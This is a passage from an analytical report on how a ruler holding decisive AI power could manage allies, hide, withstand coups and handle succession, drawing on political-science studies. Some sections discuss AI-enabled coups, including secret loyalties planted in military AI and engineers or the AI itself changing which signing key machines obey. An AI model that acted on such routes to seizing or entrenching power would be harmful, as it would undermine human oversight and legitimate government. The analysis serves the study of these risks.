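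The other two conditions concern the masses. Elites who fear mass rule have a reason to stay loyal once they are in the government. Malaysian business elites feared communism, and white South Africans under apartheid feared rule by the African majority. The last condition is how much the elites' cooperation strengthens the state. If it makes the state strong enough to hold off the masses, a bigger threat from the masses can leave the ruler safer.

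A ruler with decisive AI power would have little to fear from civil war, and therefore much less reason to share power with rivals. But AI could also end the fear of revolution that kept some elites loyal. Officials who no longer needed the ruler's protection might be more willing to attempt a coup, as long as they still had some control over the AI systems.

Sharing power with rivals also makes them better able to overthrow the ruler. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement split the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister then used his troops to attack the government, and won in 1982.

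In Paine's model, a peaceful deal requires that the opposition can credibly threaten a revolt, that it will accept the best deal on offer, and that the ruler prefers a deal to a fight. The ruler may prefer to fight even when sharing power would prevent a revolt, because the ruler wants to gain as much as possible over a lifetime, not merely to stay in office. A ruler who is strong now may choose to fight rather than bargain later from a weak position.

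### What the allies' threat is worth

In an illustrative example, allies who rebel win 60 with probability *p* and otherwise lose 20. Rebelling brings them 60*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 80*p* − 20 on average, so the ruler has to offer them at least that much to keep them loyal. The minimum offer is 20 at *p* = 0.5, 12 at *p* = 0.4, and nothing at *p* = 0.25 or below.

AI lowers *p* if it helps the ruler discover plots or defeat mutinies. It also lowers the value of the work that allies can withhold. One effect can occur without the other, and the ruler may then still have a reason to share power.

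Suppose surveillance cuts *p* to 0.2, but the allies still run the power stations, and their work is worth 30 to the ruler. They have no hope of overthrowing the ruler, but they can go on strike, and the ruler would give up anything up to 30 to get them back to work. How much the ruler actually gave up would depend on how long they could hold out and whether anybody could replace them.

Now suppose machines do all the work, but a general still commands part of the drone fleet, so *p* remains 0.4. The ruler no longer needs the general's work but still has to offer 12. Retiring the general would save the money, but trying to take away the drones might provoke the coup that the payment is meant to prevent.

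The ruler can avoid giving the allies anything only if *p* is 0.25 or less and nobody needs their work. In the maintainer stage, a few engineers might have both kinds of leverage.

Paying allies is not sharing power with them, because the ruler can stop the payments. The ruler needs to share power only if the allies will not trust a promise of future payments. They have the most reason to distrust that promise shortly before the ruler gains decisive AI power.

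### Allies who can see what is coming

Suppose *p* is 0.5 this year, but everybody expects new AI systems to cut it to 0.2 next year. Rebelling now is worth 20 to the allies. The ruler can afford to pay only 10 this year and promises another 10 next year. By then the allies will be no threat, so the ruler will have no reason to pay, and the allies know it. They expect 10 from loyalty and 20 from rebellion, so they rebel.

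Giving the allies some control over the new systems could preserve the deal. If that control kept *p* at 0.375 next year, rebelling would still be worth 10, so the ruler would have a reason to make the second payment and the allies could risk waiting for it.

Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state and so strengthen potential challengers. A seat on an AI oversight board would not do this if the board only received reports. A veto over who may retrain the military's systems might, unless the ruler could have a second set of systems built without the veto holder's consent. In an extension of Paine's 2024 model, the ruler periodically gets a chance to go back on the power-sharing deal. Giving the opposition more power makes those chances rarer, which is part of why it helps to keep the peace.

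The ruler may still refuse to share power. Suppose the only kind of control the ruler could share would raise *p* to 0.7, allowing the allies to demand 36. If keeping power is worth 60 to the ruler, sharing leaves 24, while fighting immediately at even odds is worth 30. Both sides would be better off with a payment of 25 than a fight, but the allies, like the ruler, have a commitment problem because they cannot credibly promise to settle for 25 once they can demand 36.

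*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler whose strength can keep growing. The opposition sometimes gets a chance to fight, and the ruler sometimes gets a chance to grab more power, up to a physical limit that depends on things like military technology. If that limit is intermediate, the two sides can settle on a lower one, which the ruler respects because the opposition would fight if the ruler exceeded it. Mutual suspicion can destroy this arrangement even when both sides would prefer it. If the physical limit is extremely high, no such arrangement is possible, and the opposition has reason to fight before the ruler becomes too powerful. AI that could make a ruler almost certain to win would raise the limit to this level.

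The strongest person can lose a struggle for power. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than they do. If four people have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones have 12 between them and can eliminate the strongest. They can then trust one another, because none of them can beat the other two together, and any pair that eliminated the third would leave its weaker member at the mercy of the stronger. Keeping the strongest person would be dangerous, since 10 is more than any two of them have. The economists who built the model compare this to Soviet leaders' elimination of Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death. If the strongest person's power grew from 10 to 13, the other three could no longer eliminate that person, so they have to act before then.

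People the ruler needs to build the systems can also refuse to help. They are in much the same position as Myerson's supporters, since a ruler who will need nobody after winning cannot credibly promise to reward them. An engineer or general who foresees this has little reason to help without first getting some lasting control.

Refusal works only if enough people refuse. If five teams could build the system and the ruler needs one, each team may expect another to accept and decide to take the money itself. The ruler could also look for people who share the cause or are too frightened to say no.

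The allies also have to see the danger in time. In the example with two payments, suppose they wrongly expect *p* to fall only to 0.4 next year. They would then expect their threat to be worth 12. That would be enough to make the ruler pay the promised 10, so they would stay loyal. When *p* fell to 0.2 instead, they would get nothing, and it would be too late to rebel. A ruler therefore has a reason to make new AI systems look less powerful than they are.

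## The theory of hiding who rules

A ruler can hide how powerful a new AI system is and still command it openly. Hiding who commands it is harder, because soldiers and machines need some way to tell whose orders to follow.

### Hiding where the ruler is

A secret location protects mainly against assassins and foreign missiles. It does little against a coup, because plotters can take the ministries, the barracks and the radio station without going near the ruler. When Turkish officers seized Ankara early on 27 May 1960, the prime minister, Adnan Menderes, was away in Eskişehir. They announced their takeover on the radio at 4.36 a.m. and arrested him later that day, as Hale (2018) recounts in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*. Menderes's trip was not secret, but he would have lost the capital even if it had been.

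Hiding also weakens the ruler's contact with the government. All messages have to pass through the few people who know the ruler's address, and they can delay, alter or invent them. Officials who never see the ruler may start to wonder who is really in charge, as happened in Iran. *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was still unseen and unheard six months into a war.

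### Hiding who the ruler is

Hiding behind a proxy protects a ruler from more kinds of enemy. Assassins, foreign states and angry crowds go after the person they hold responsible, and if they kill or drive out the proxy, the ruler can find another. Coup plotters who don't know the secret may make the same mistake and seize an office that never controlled the troops.

A hidden ruler's proxy knows who really rules and can stop taking instructions. An ordinary ruler could publicly dismiss a disobedient minister, but a hidden ruler would first have to convince officials that he or she had been in charge all along, while the proxy denied it. A hidden ruler also cannot publicly name an heir, though that may be no loss if a named heir would become a rival.

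The company executives in 80,000 Hours' scenario avoid part of this problem because they steer the council through its AI systems and no member can betray them by refusing an order. Their influence lasts only as long as the council keeps using those systems.

### Decoys and proxies in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether a stand-in has authority. Suppose a visible ruler faces a 10% risk of being killed each year. The ruler then takes on four stand-ins whom attackers cannot tell from the ruler. An attacker who picks at random chooses the ruler one time in five, so the yearly risk falls to 2%.

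If the stand-ins are decoys without authority, the total risk is 2%. Suppose instead that they are proxies who can give valid orders, and that each has a 2% chance per year of usurping the ruler. To keep power through the year, the ruler must escape assassination and all four proxies must stay loyal. The chance of that is 0.98 × 0.98⁴, or 90.4%, so the total risk is 9.6%, hardly better than ruling openly. If each proxy has a 3% chance of usurping the ruler, the total risk is 13.2%, which is worse. Using proxies is as risky as ruling openly when each proxy's chance is about 2.1%.

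| Number of stand-ins | Total yearly risk with decoys | With proxies, 2% chance each of usurping | With proxies, 3% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 2% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| 9 | 1% | 17.5% | 24.7% |

Extra decoys always help, though each helps less than the one before. But the ruler does best with only one proxy, because a second increases the risk of betrayal more than it reduces the risk of assassination.

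These figures assume that stand-ins don't change how often attackers strike, that each attack targets one person at random, and that attackers don't try again after hitting the wrong one. They also assume that no proxy's decision to rebel affects another's, and that the chance of an assassination is the same whether or not anyone rebels.

Real stand-ins would probably break some of these assumptions. If a servant has a one in four chance of telling the attackers which person is the ruler, the risk with four decoys doubles to 4%. If the attackers can strike all five people at once, the risk returns to 10%. Proxies might also act together, so that either all four rebel or none does. If the chance of a joint rebellion is 2%, the total risk is only 4%. But 2% is probably too low, because four proxies who trust one another would be more likely to rebel and to succeed.

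The stand-ins take on most of the ruler's danger. Attackers in the example are as active as before, so each year there is an 8% chance that one of the four stand-ins dies in the ruler's place. A ruler might have to pay the stand-ins well or force them to serve.

### Hiding whose orders count

A ruler can also be famous and easy to find while hardly anyone knows which officials have real power. Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, describes Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union this way. She thought that the more visible a government agency was in such a state, the less power it had, and that "real power begins where secrecy begins." The Soviet constitution gave the highest authority to elected councils, the soviets. But the Communist Party, which recruited its members openly, had more power than the soviets, and the secret police had more than the party.

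The Nazis kept old offices open and set up rivals beside them. They left the foreign ministry almost untouched, but they also had foreign affairs handled by a party bureau under Alfred Rosenberg, another under Joachim von Ribbentrop, and an office of the SS, the party's elite force. Some ministers were weaker than their subordinates. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, in practice answered to Heinrich Himmler, the police chief who was formally under him.

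Power also moved without any announcement. Rosenberg's institute for studying "the Jewish question" opened in Frankfurt in 1940 and overshadowed an older one in Munich, which stayed open. The Frankfurt institute was supposed to receive the libraries looted from Europe's Jews, but the most valuable parts went to Adolf Eichmann's department of the Gestapo in Berlin.

Arendt thought this confusion made the dictator independent of everyone below him. An official who wanted to sabotage a policy could not tell which office mattered, and the leader could give the work to another office without the saboteur learning that he had failed. The leader could also change his mind at the last moment, because one branch of the police might be preparing a medal for a factory director while another prepared the director's arrest. Above all, only the leader knew how the parts fitted together, and Stalin regularly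 removed potential successors who came to know too much.

The system was very wasteful. Conflicting orders held up work until the leader decided between them, and officials moved so often that they learned little about their jobs. Even trusted units received deliberately vague orders and had to guess what the leader wanted.

A hidden chain of command mainly lowers the risk of a coup. Arendt was struck by how rarely insiders rebelled. By her count, only one dissatisfied Nazi joined the army officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. But she had only two regimes to study, and Stalin shot almost everyone who might have led a palace revolt, which could explain why there was none even if secrecy had no effect.

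Neither dictator hid himself. Arendt's totalitarian leader claims personal responsibility for everything done by his officials, who have authority only because they act in his name. The men around him had few illusions about his abilities, but they protected him because they thought everything would collapse without him. Her account therefore supports hiding the chain of command beneath a famous ruler, but not hiding the ruler himself, because officials cannot get authority by acting in the name of someone nobody has heard of.

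### Backing the side that will win

Once a coup has begun, its outcome depends partly on what officers do while they are unsure who is in charge. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied their choices in *Seizing Power* (2014), which treats a coup as a coordination game. He defines this as a situation where people want to do whatever the others are doing, so each acts on beliefs about the rest (quoted in Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Other scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

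Suppose officers keep their posts if they back the winning side in a coup and go to prison if they back the losing side. An officer will then join a coup if he thinks it will probably succeed. A thousand officers who all prefer the ruler will therefore desert him if each expects the others to. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of the subject, says that a plotter with a tenth of the army can win if the remaining officers don't know that most of them still support the ruler.

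*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes Singh's interviews with officers from both sides of several coups in Ghana. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They chose the side they thought would win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Singh also collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, according to Albrecht and colleagues. Hale reports that in Singh's data, almost 70% of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by colonels and majors and under 30% of those led by lower ranks. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they can more easily persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded. But generals also command more troops, so the figures fit the battle theory nearly as well.

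The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. In the account Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side spread false reports that many soldiers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters became so unsure of their own troops that they called off an attack on the parliament.

Critics think Singh overstates the importance of information. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, where the plotters controlled the messages and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup". Senior officers hesitated to oppose them, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh neglects ideology. The evidence also has no bearing on lone assassins, whom Singh's definition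 of a coup excludes, as Anderson (2016) notes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, also models coups as a coordination problem but doubts that success rates reveal much about the regimes they target. In this account, plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so about half of all coups succeed whatever the ruler does. If this is correct, a ruler's secrecy could deter coup attempts without changing their success rate.

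### When nobody can see the ruler

Singh explains in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters begin by creating doubt about who is in charge and then take charge themselves. If nobody can identify the ruler, that doubt already exists.

Visible rulers have sometimes stopped a coup by speaking. King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in uniform during the attempted coup of 1981, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. In Turkey in 2016, rumours spread that President Erdoğan was in a plane over Germany seeking asylum, until he spoke to the country through an aide's phone. Orbach gives much of the credit in Turkey to the crowds who surrounded the tanks, so the call was probably only part of the reason the coup failed. His account of Germany in July 1944 shows the effect of doubt more clearly. Many officers believed the plotters'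 assurances while it was uncertain whether Hitler was alive. After Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert it.

In February 1936, Japan's emperor was a remote ruler who reigned but seldom intervened in government. That month, junior officers murdered several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo, hoping to replace the emperor's "traitorous advisors" with themselves and their friends. On the first day the army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers showed signs of joining the revolt. The emperor then ordered the generals to crush it and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. According to Orbach, nobody important could support the rebels after that.

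The emperor could do this because everyone knew who he was. If nobody had known the ruler's face or voice, the rebels could have claimed that the ruler was on their side, and loyal officers would have had no way to check.

Secrecy can also hinder plotters. In 1944 both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. If soldiers were similarly loyal to a hidden ruler, plotters would have to prove that they had killed or captured someone nobody could recognise. Which side gains more from the confusion probably depends on what soldiers do when in doubt. They protect the ruler if they carry on with their usual orders, but if they stay in barracks, a few committed units can take the capital.

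Hiding may also deprive the ruler of a reputation for survival. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), surviving past coups shows officers that a regime is strong. They may then hold back however unhappy they become, because each expects no one else to rebel. Officers who could not identify the ruler would know only that some government had survived, possibly under a different ruler.

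### Proving that an order is genuine

Machines can obey a ruler without guessing which side will win if they have a reliable test of whether an order comes from the ruler. A digital signature is one such test. The ruler signs each order with a secret number, called a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A ruler could then command from an unknown place under an unknown name, and loyal forces could still identify which orders to obey.

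But a signature proves only that somebody used the key. A thief could use it, a kidnapper could force the ruler to use it, and an aide could keep using it after the ruler died. The machines would still obey, and since nobody saw the ruler, the change in control might go unnoticed.

One remedy is to divide the key among five people so that any three of them can sign together. If each has a 5% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are disloyal is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. People who meet regularly are not independent, so the real chance would be higher. If the ruler cannot sign without the others, the ruler has also begun to share power with them.

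The ruler could instead keep a complete key and split a spare among the five people. The government could then carry on after the ruler's death, but three of the five could also overthrow a living ruler. Or the ruler could sign a message every day, with authority passing to an heir after a week without one. The heir could then take power by cutting off the ruler's communications for a week.

All these arrangements depend on the machines that check the signatures. In the maintainer stage, an engineer who changed which public key the machines accepted could take over the army without forging a signature. Davidson tells AXRP that it could be enough for only 10% of the machines to have a secret loyalty, as long as the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Under full automation, the ruler would have to trust the AI not to change the key itself.

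A valid signature is not enough to hold human officers together. A signed message that reaches each of them privately may convince them all that the ruler is alive, but none of them knows whether the others have seen it. Singh told On the Media something similar about Twitter, which spreads information privately. A broadcast does more than private messages to hold an army together, because officers who hear it know that the others have heard it too.

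### Cheap doubles and better trackers

With synthetic voice and video, a ruler can have any number of on-screen stand-ins. A simulated ruler can give a speech every evening and cannot be shot. It cannot usurp anyone by only making speeches, but its operators might if officials treated its words as orders. The ruler would then have a proxy again, and might not know which operator it was.

Plotters can use the same tools to fake the ruler resigning or endorsing the coup. Once officers know how easy such forgeries are, they will also have less reason to believe a genuine broadcast. Juan Carlos could rely on a television broadcast because viewers had little reason to doubt that they were watching the king. If people stopped trusting broadcasts, a visible ruler could still appear before witnesses, but a hidden ruler would have to come out of hiding to do so.

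AI also makes people easier to find. Software can compare travel records, purchases, phone traffic and writing style on a scale no team of detectives could manage, and a real ruler leaves traces that are hard to fake, such as messages sent shortly before the government acts. Suppose this raised an attacker's chance of choosing the right target in the earlier example from one in five to one in two. The risk with four decoys would rise from 2% to 5%. With four proxies who each had a 2% chance of seizing power, the total risk would rise to 12.4%, more than the ruler faced without any stand-ins.

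A ruler with decisive AI power could restrict such software at home but not in foreign intelligence services. The ruler's own surveillance system could also reveal the ruler's location. If it recorded the ruler's movements, anyone with access could find the ruler, and if it left them out, the gap in the records might show where to look.

### Deterrence and legitimacy

Part of a ruler's safety comes from the fear of revenge. An order for machines to avenge the ruler would deter only people who knew about it and believed the machines would still obey it after the ruler's death. A hidden ruler could announce the threat anonymously, but it would probably be less convincing because no one could tell whether there was still a ruler to avenge.

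An anonymous ruler has a harder time winning legitimacy, because the beliefs Hume described about who has a right to power are usually about a known person, family or office. Showing one's face also signals confidence. Singh tells On the Media that the Turkish plotters of 2016 made a mistake by having a newscaster read an anonymous statement. A general who appears on television himself is risking a great deal on the coup, so people believe he expects to win. A ruler who stayed hidden during a coup would give officers the impression that he does not expect to win.

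Under full automation, a ruler might not care what officers or subjects thought. Until then, a hidden ruler could gain legitimacy by ruling through a popular figurehead. But soldiers willing to defend the figurehead against plotters might also do so against the ruler.

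## Statistics on coups, succession and assassination

Political scientists have collected records of how rulers fell, covering coups, royal successions and assassination attempts, in some cases going back a thousand years. These records give some idea of which dangers matter most.

### How dictators lose power

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people in their own government. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally, lost an election or handed over power under an established procedure. He could tell how 303 of them lost office.

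| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one. Coups remain by far the most common way for leaders to leave office, even excluding those who lasted less than a year.

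A ruler with decisive AI power would have least to fear from uprisings, pressure to democratise and foreign intervention. Excluding those leaves 225 cases, and insiders were responsible for 205 of them. This is only a rough guide, since AI might also replace many of the insiders.

The categories also overlap. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. Protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against protesters, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik treats this as an uprising, but the protesters might well have lost if the soldiers had kept shooting.

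Svolik's figures are shares of exits from office, so they don't give a ruler's chance of being killed in a given year. Calculating that chance from the 20 assassinations in 63 years would also require the total number of years that all rulers spent in office, including those who died naturally.

Coups make up a much smaller share in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. A 2019 draft of Paine's *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* cites their finding that successful coups account for 35% of the collapses of authoritarian regimes since 1945, more than any other cause.

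The two figures differ largely because Svolik counts leaders, while Geddes and her colleagues count regimes. They define a regime as the group in power and its rules for choosing leaders. Khrushchev's fall does not count as a regime collapse because the Communist Party kept ruling. A general who wants to replace the leader but keep the system threatens only the leader. The Institutional Revolutionary Party's loss of the Mexican presidency in the 2000 election ended a regime, but it is not on Svolik's list because nobody broke the constitution.

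The most relevant cases for a ruler with decisive AI power are probably the dictators Svolik calls established, meaning that their allies could no longer threaten them. He observes that when such rulers leave office, their inner circle is usually not the cause. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A ruler whom no army or uprising could defeat would stay in power until death, as Stalin did, and would still face the problem of succession.

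### Loyal people are scarce

Much of the statistical work on coup-proofing concerns counterbalancing. It follows Quinlivan's influential *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made themselves so resistant to coups.

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Hafez al-Asad then seized power and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded.

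Quinlivan finds that the rulers of all three countries took the same measures. They gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives or members of their own sect or tribe. They built a second army beside the regular one and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular army and funded all of these measures.

The first of these measures is limited by the size of the ruler's own group. Asad's sect, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4% of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but a government suppressing a violent conflict may need 20, as in Northern Ireland. Saddam's own tribe was about 0.1%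 of Iraqis and, by the same calculation, could have supplied about one man for every 7,000 people.

This is why such rulers had to let outsiders into their armies. AI could remove the limit even in the maintainer stage, because a tribe too small to police a city might still supply enough engineers, if it had people with the right training.

The measures weakened each army by organising it to guard against itself. A ruler with decisive AI power could tolerate some loss of military strength that would often endanger an ordinary ruler. None of Quinlivan's three regimes has since fallen to a coup, but an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024.

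Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so the study cannot show whether other rulers did the same things and fell anyway.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and gives a less favourable assessment of coup-proofing. Coups became rarer over the period, but the danger to rulers over their time in office remained high. Both can be true if rulers stay in office longer. Suppose one ruler faces a 20% risk of a coup each year and would otherwise rule for four years, while another faces a 4% risk and would otherwise rule for twenty. Coups will be much rarer in the second country, but the chance that one eventually removes the ruler is 59% in the first case and 56% in the second. Coup-proofing of this kind gives the ruler more time in power, which may be all the ruler wants.

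### Who counterbalances

*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) points out that a country may have no coups because the risk is low or because its ruler guards against them. France and Syria had both gone more than thirty years without a successful coup by then, but few specialists would have called Syria safe. If Asad had stopped guarding against his officers, they would probably have started plotting again.

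They therefore measure risk by the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the government and the country's history of coups, all of which change slowly. Across 124 countries between 1966 and 1986, governments at higher risk divided their forces more. The measure of division combines the number of separate military organisations with the relative size of paramilitary forces. The predicted division score is about one and a half standard deviations higher for the country at greatest risk than for the safest, a large difference. The result holds after allowing for wealth, military rule, unrest and regional conflict.

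The study does not test whether dividing the forces works, and its data on divided forces end in 1986. But it establishes that rulers who counterbalance are not a random sample of rulers. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, cites later work by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt, who found that authoritarian governments tend to have more rival forces than democracies. Rulers also seem to copy one another. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, argues that rulers deciding how far to divide the army look at what countries with similar institutions or a similar history of coups do.

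Belkin and Schofer also tried to predict coups. Their best model flagged two-thirds of the country-years that had a coup or an attempt between 1960 and 2000, but almost four in five of its warnings were false. A ruler who arrested generals based on such warnings would mostly arrest innocent ones, and might frighten others into acting first. AI might predict coups better, but they are so rare that even a good system would produce many false alarms.

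### Whether counterbalancing works

Erica De Bruin has done the most thorough work on whether counterbalancing stops coups. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to catalogue the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She recorded who supervised each force, how it was equipped and where it was deployed, so she could identify those able to resist the army. Unlike many earlier researchers, she studied rulers who fell as well as rulers who survived.

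De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, concludes that counterbalancing makes coups fail but does not stop people from attempting them. She also uses sixteen case studies to examine why these coups fail. Separate forces might defeat a coup because their commanders seldom meet and cannot plot together, or because some of the forces fight back. The cases mostly support the second explanation.

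A palace guard has good reason to fight a coup, because plotters who take power will see the guard as a threat and may disband it, and they cannot convincingly promise not to. This is another commitment problem, but this one helps the ruler. A guard that is certain to fight also makes the plotters look less likely to win, which matters if Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to succeed.

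Creating a new force is dangerous because the army may resent losing money and status to it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports her finding that creating such a force makes a coup attempt more likely in the following year. The risk rises after a ruler creates a popular militia or a new intelligence service, but she found no statistically significant rise for a presidential guard or a militarised police force.

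Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba created paramilitary police and survived. Modibo Keita of Mali built up a popular militia and fell in 1968, as the statistics would suggest. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard, supposedly one of the safer options, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

In an invented example, a ruler faces a 6% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 3%. A new guard cuts the success rate to 30% but angers the army, which doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year. The risk of losing power is then 3.6% in the first year and, if the army's anger fades, 1.8% in each later year. By the end of the second year, the ruler's total risk is lower than it would have been without the guard.

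De Bruin admits that she cannot prove that new forces provoke coups, because a ruler who creates a guard may have sensed trouble and would have faced a coup anyway. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when the army may retaliate, and how a failed coup affects their chances of doing so. If rulers tend to create new forces just after a failed coup, when officers are already restless, the rise in coup attempts would partly reflect that existing unrest.

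The benefit is also less certain than De Bruin's main result suggests. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), whose own research had left them unimpressed by counterbalancing, wanted to see whether the results on coup success hold up under other measures of counterbalancing.

Finally, a force strong enough to resist a coup can turn it into a civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when another armed force counterbalances the military. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup was bloodless, but a 1965 coup grew into a civil war. A ruler who split drones between two commanders would run the same risk, though neither side would have overwhelming force.

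### Sharing posts and commands

The evidence on power-sharing is thinner than the evidence on counterbalancing, and it points in two directions.

The 2019 draft of Paine's article uses data that the political scientist Philip Roessler collected on African ethnic groups since 1945. Groups with cabinet posts or similar positions were 2.2 times as likely to carry out a successful coup as groups without them. But Paine also found that authoritarian regimes between 1945 and 2010 had armed conflict in 30% of the years when the government excluded ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population, compared with 15% of other years.

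These comparisons do not prove that exclusion causes wars, since rulers may exclude groups they already expect to rebel. Taken at face value, though, they give little reason to share authority if the ruler has decisive AI power and could defeat a rebellion anyway.

Sharing military command seems to go well for rulers of regimes founded by victorious rebels, such as Yoweri Museveni's in Uganda. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine (2022) compared African regimes between 1960 and 2017 and found that these rebel regimes broke down less often than other authoritarian regimes and had fewer coups. They were also more likely to have someone other than the ruler as defence minister, usually a high-ranking veteran of the rebellion.

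This is surprising because of what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Meng and Paine explain it by what happens during the war:

1. A rebel leader cannot win a long war without giving real control to field commanders.
2. The leader and the commanders learn over years of fighting how far they can trust one another.
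3. After victory, the rebels replace the old state army with their own, so the commanders keep their troops.
4. Promises to share power are therefore easier to believe than promises between strangers.

The main weakness is that rebels who win a long war probably had more discipline, more popular support or a stronger sense of common purpose than rebels who lost, and any of these could explain both the victory and the lack of coups. Appointing defence ministers might then be a sign of trust that already existed.

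If Meng and Paine are right, AI would remove the conditions that made these deals work. A leader who won with machines would not have to hand control to commanders during the war, and would have no old comrades to trust afterwards. The nearest equivalent might be a small team who had dealt with one another for many years while building the systems, but only those who kept some control of the systems would be comparable to commanders with troops.

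### The crown-prince problem

Every ruler eventually dies, and supporters want to know who will reward them afterwards. If nobody knows, they have a reason to look for a new patron early, especially as the ruler ages. Naming an heir reassures them but creates the crown-prince problem. The heir has to wait as long as the ruler lives, and officials concerned about their own futures gather around the heir, who then has both the motive and the means to move against the ruler. An heir whom the ruler might replace has even more reason to act soon.

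Hafez al-Asad tried to get round this problem in Syria. He groomed his eldest son, Basil, who died in a car accident in 1994. He then called back another son, Bashar, an eye doctor training in London, put him through a military academy and promoted him quickly. Svolik describes how Hafez spent his last years removing possible challengers and assembling old comrades, businessmen and party officials who would support Bashar. Because Bashar had no following of his own, he could not easily have overthrown his father, but he also needed these supporters when he took over in 2000.

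*Delivering Stability* (2014), by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, tests a more general solution, primogeniture, in which the crown goes to the ruler's eldest son. The son is usually a generation younger, so he can expect to inherit if he waits. A king's brother may be nearly the same age as the king and might die before inheriting. Suppose a king of 50 will live to 70. A brother of 48 would inherit at 68, and a son of 20 would inherit at 40. The rule also protects the son from being replaced as heir, which removes another reason to seize the throne early.

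Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones to rivals in states with primogeniture than in states that elected kings or passed the crown to brothers. By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. But states did not adopt primogeniture at random, and a king strong enough to impose it on the nobles may have been hard to overthrow anyway.

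*Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), by the same researchers, reduces this problem by examining what happened after monarchs died of natural causes, since politics does not usually determine the timing of such deaths. In 28 European states over eight centuries, a natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, and the rise was smaller where the crown was hereditary. This is fairly good evidence that successions themselves are dangerous. It is weaker evidence about primogeniture, because states did not get their succession rules by chance.

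Modern dictators can seldom rely on primogeniture, but many have written rules about who takes over. In *Countering Coups* (2017), Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein compared dictatorships since the Second World War and found fewer coup attempts where such rules existed. They argue that elites are more willing to wait if they expect an orderly succession that leaves them a chance at power. Their measure covers only the rules on paper, which a dictator can often ignore or rewrite. Secure dictators may also be more willing to write rules in the first place.

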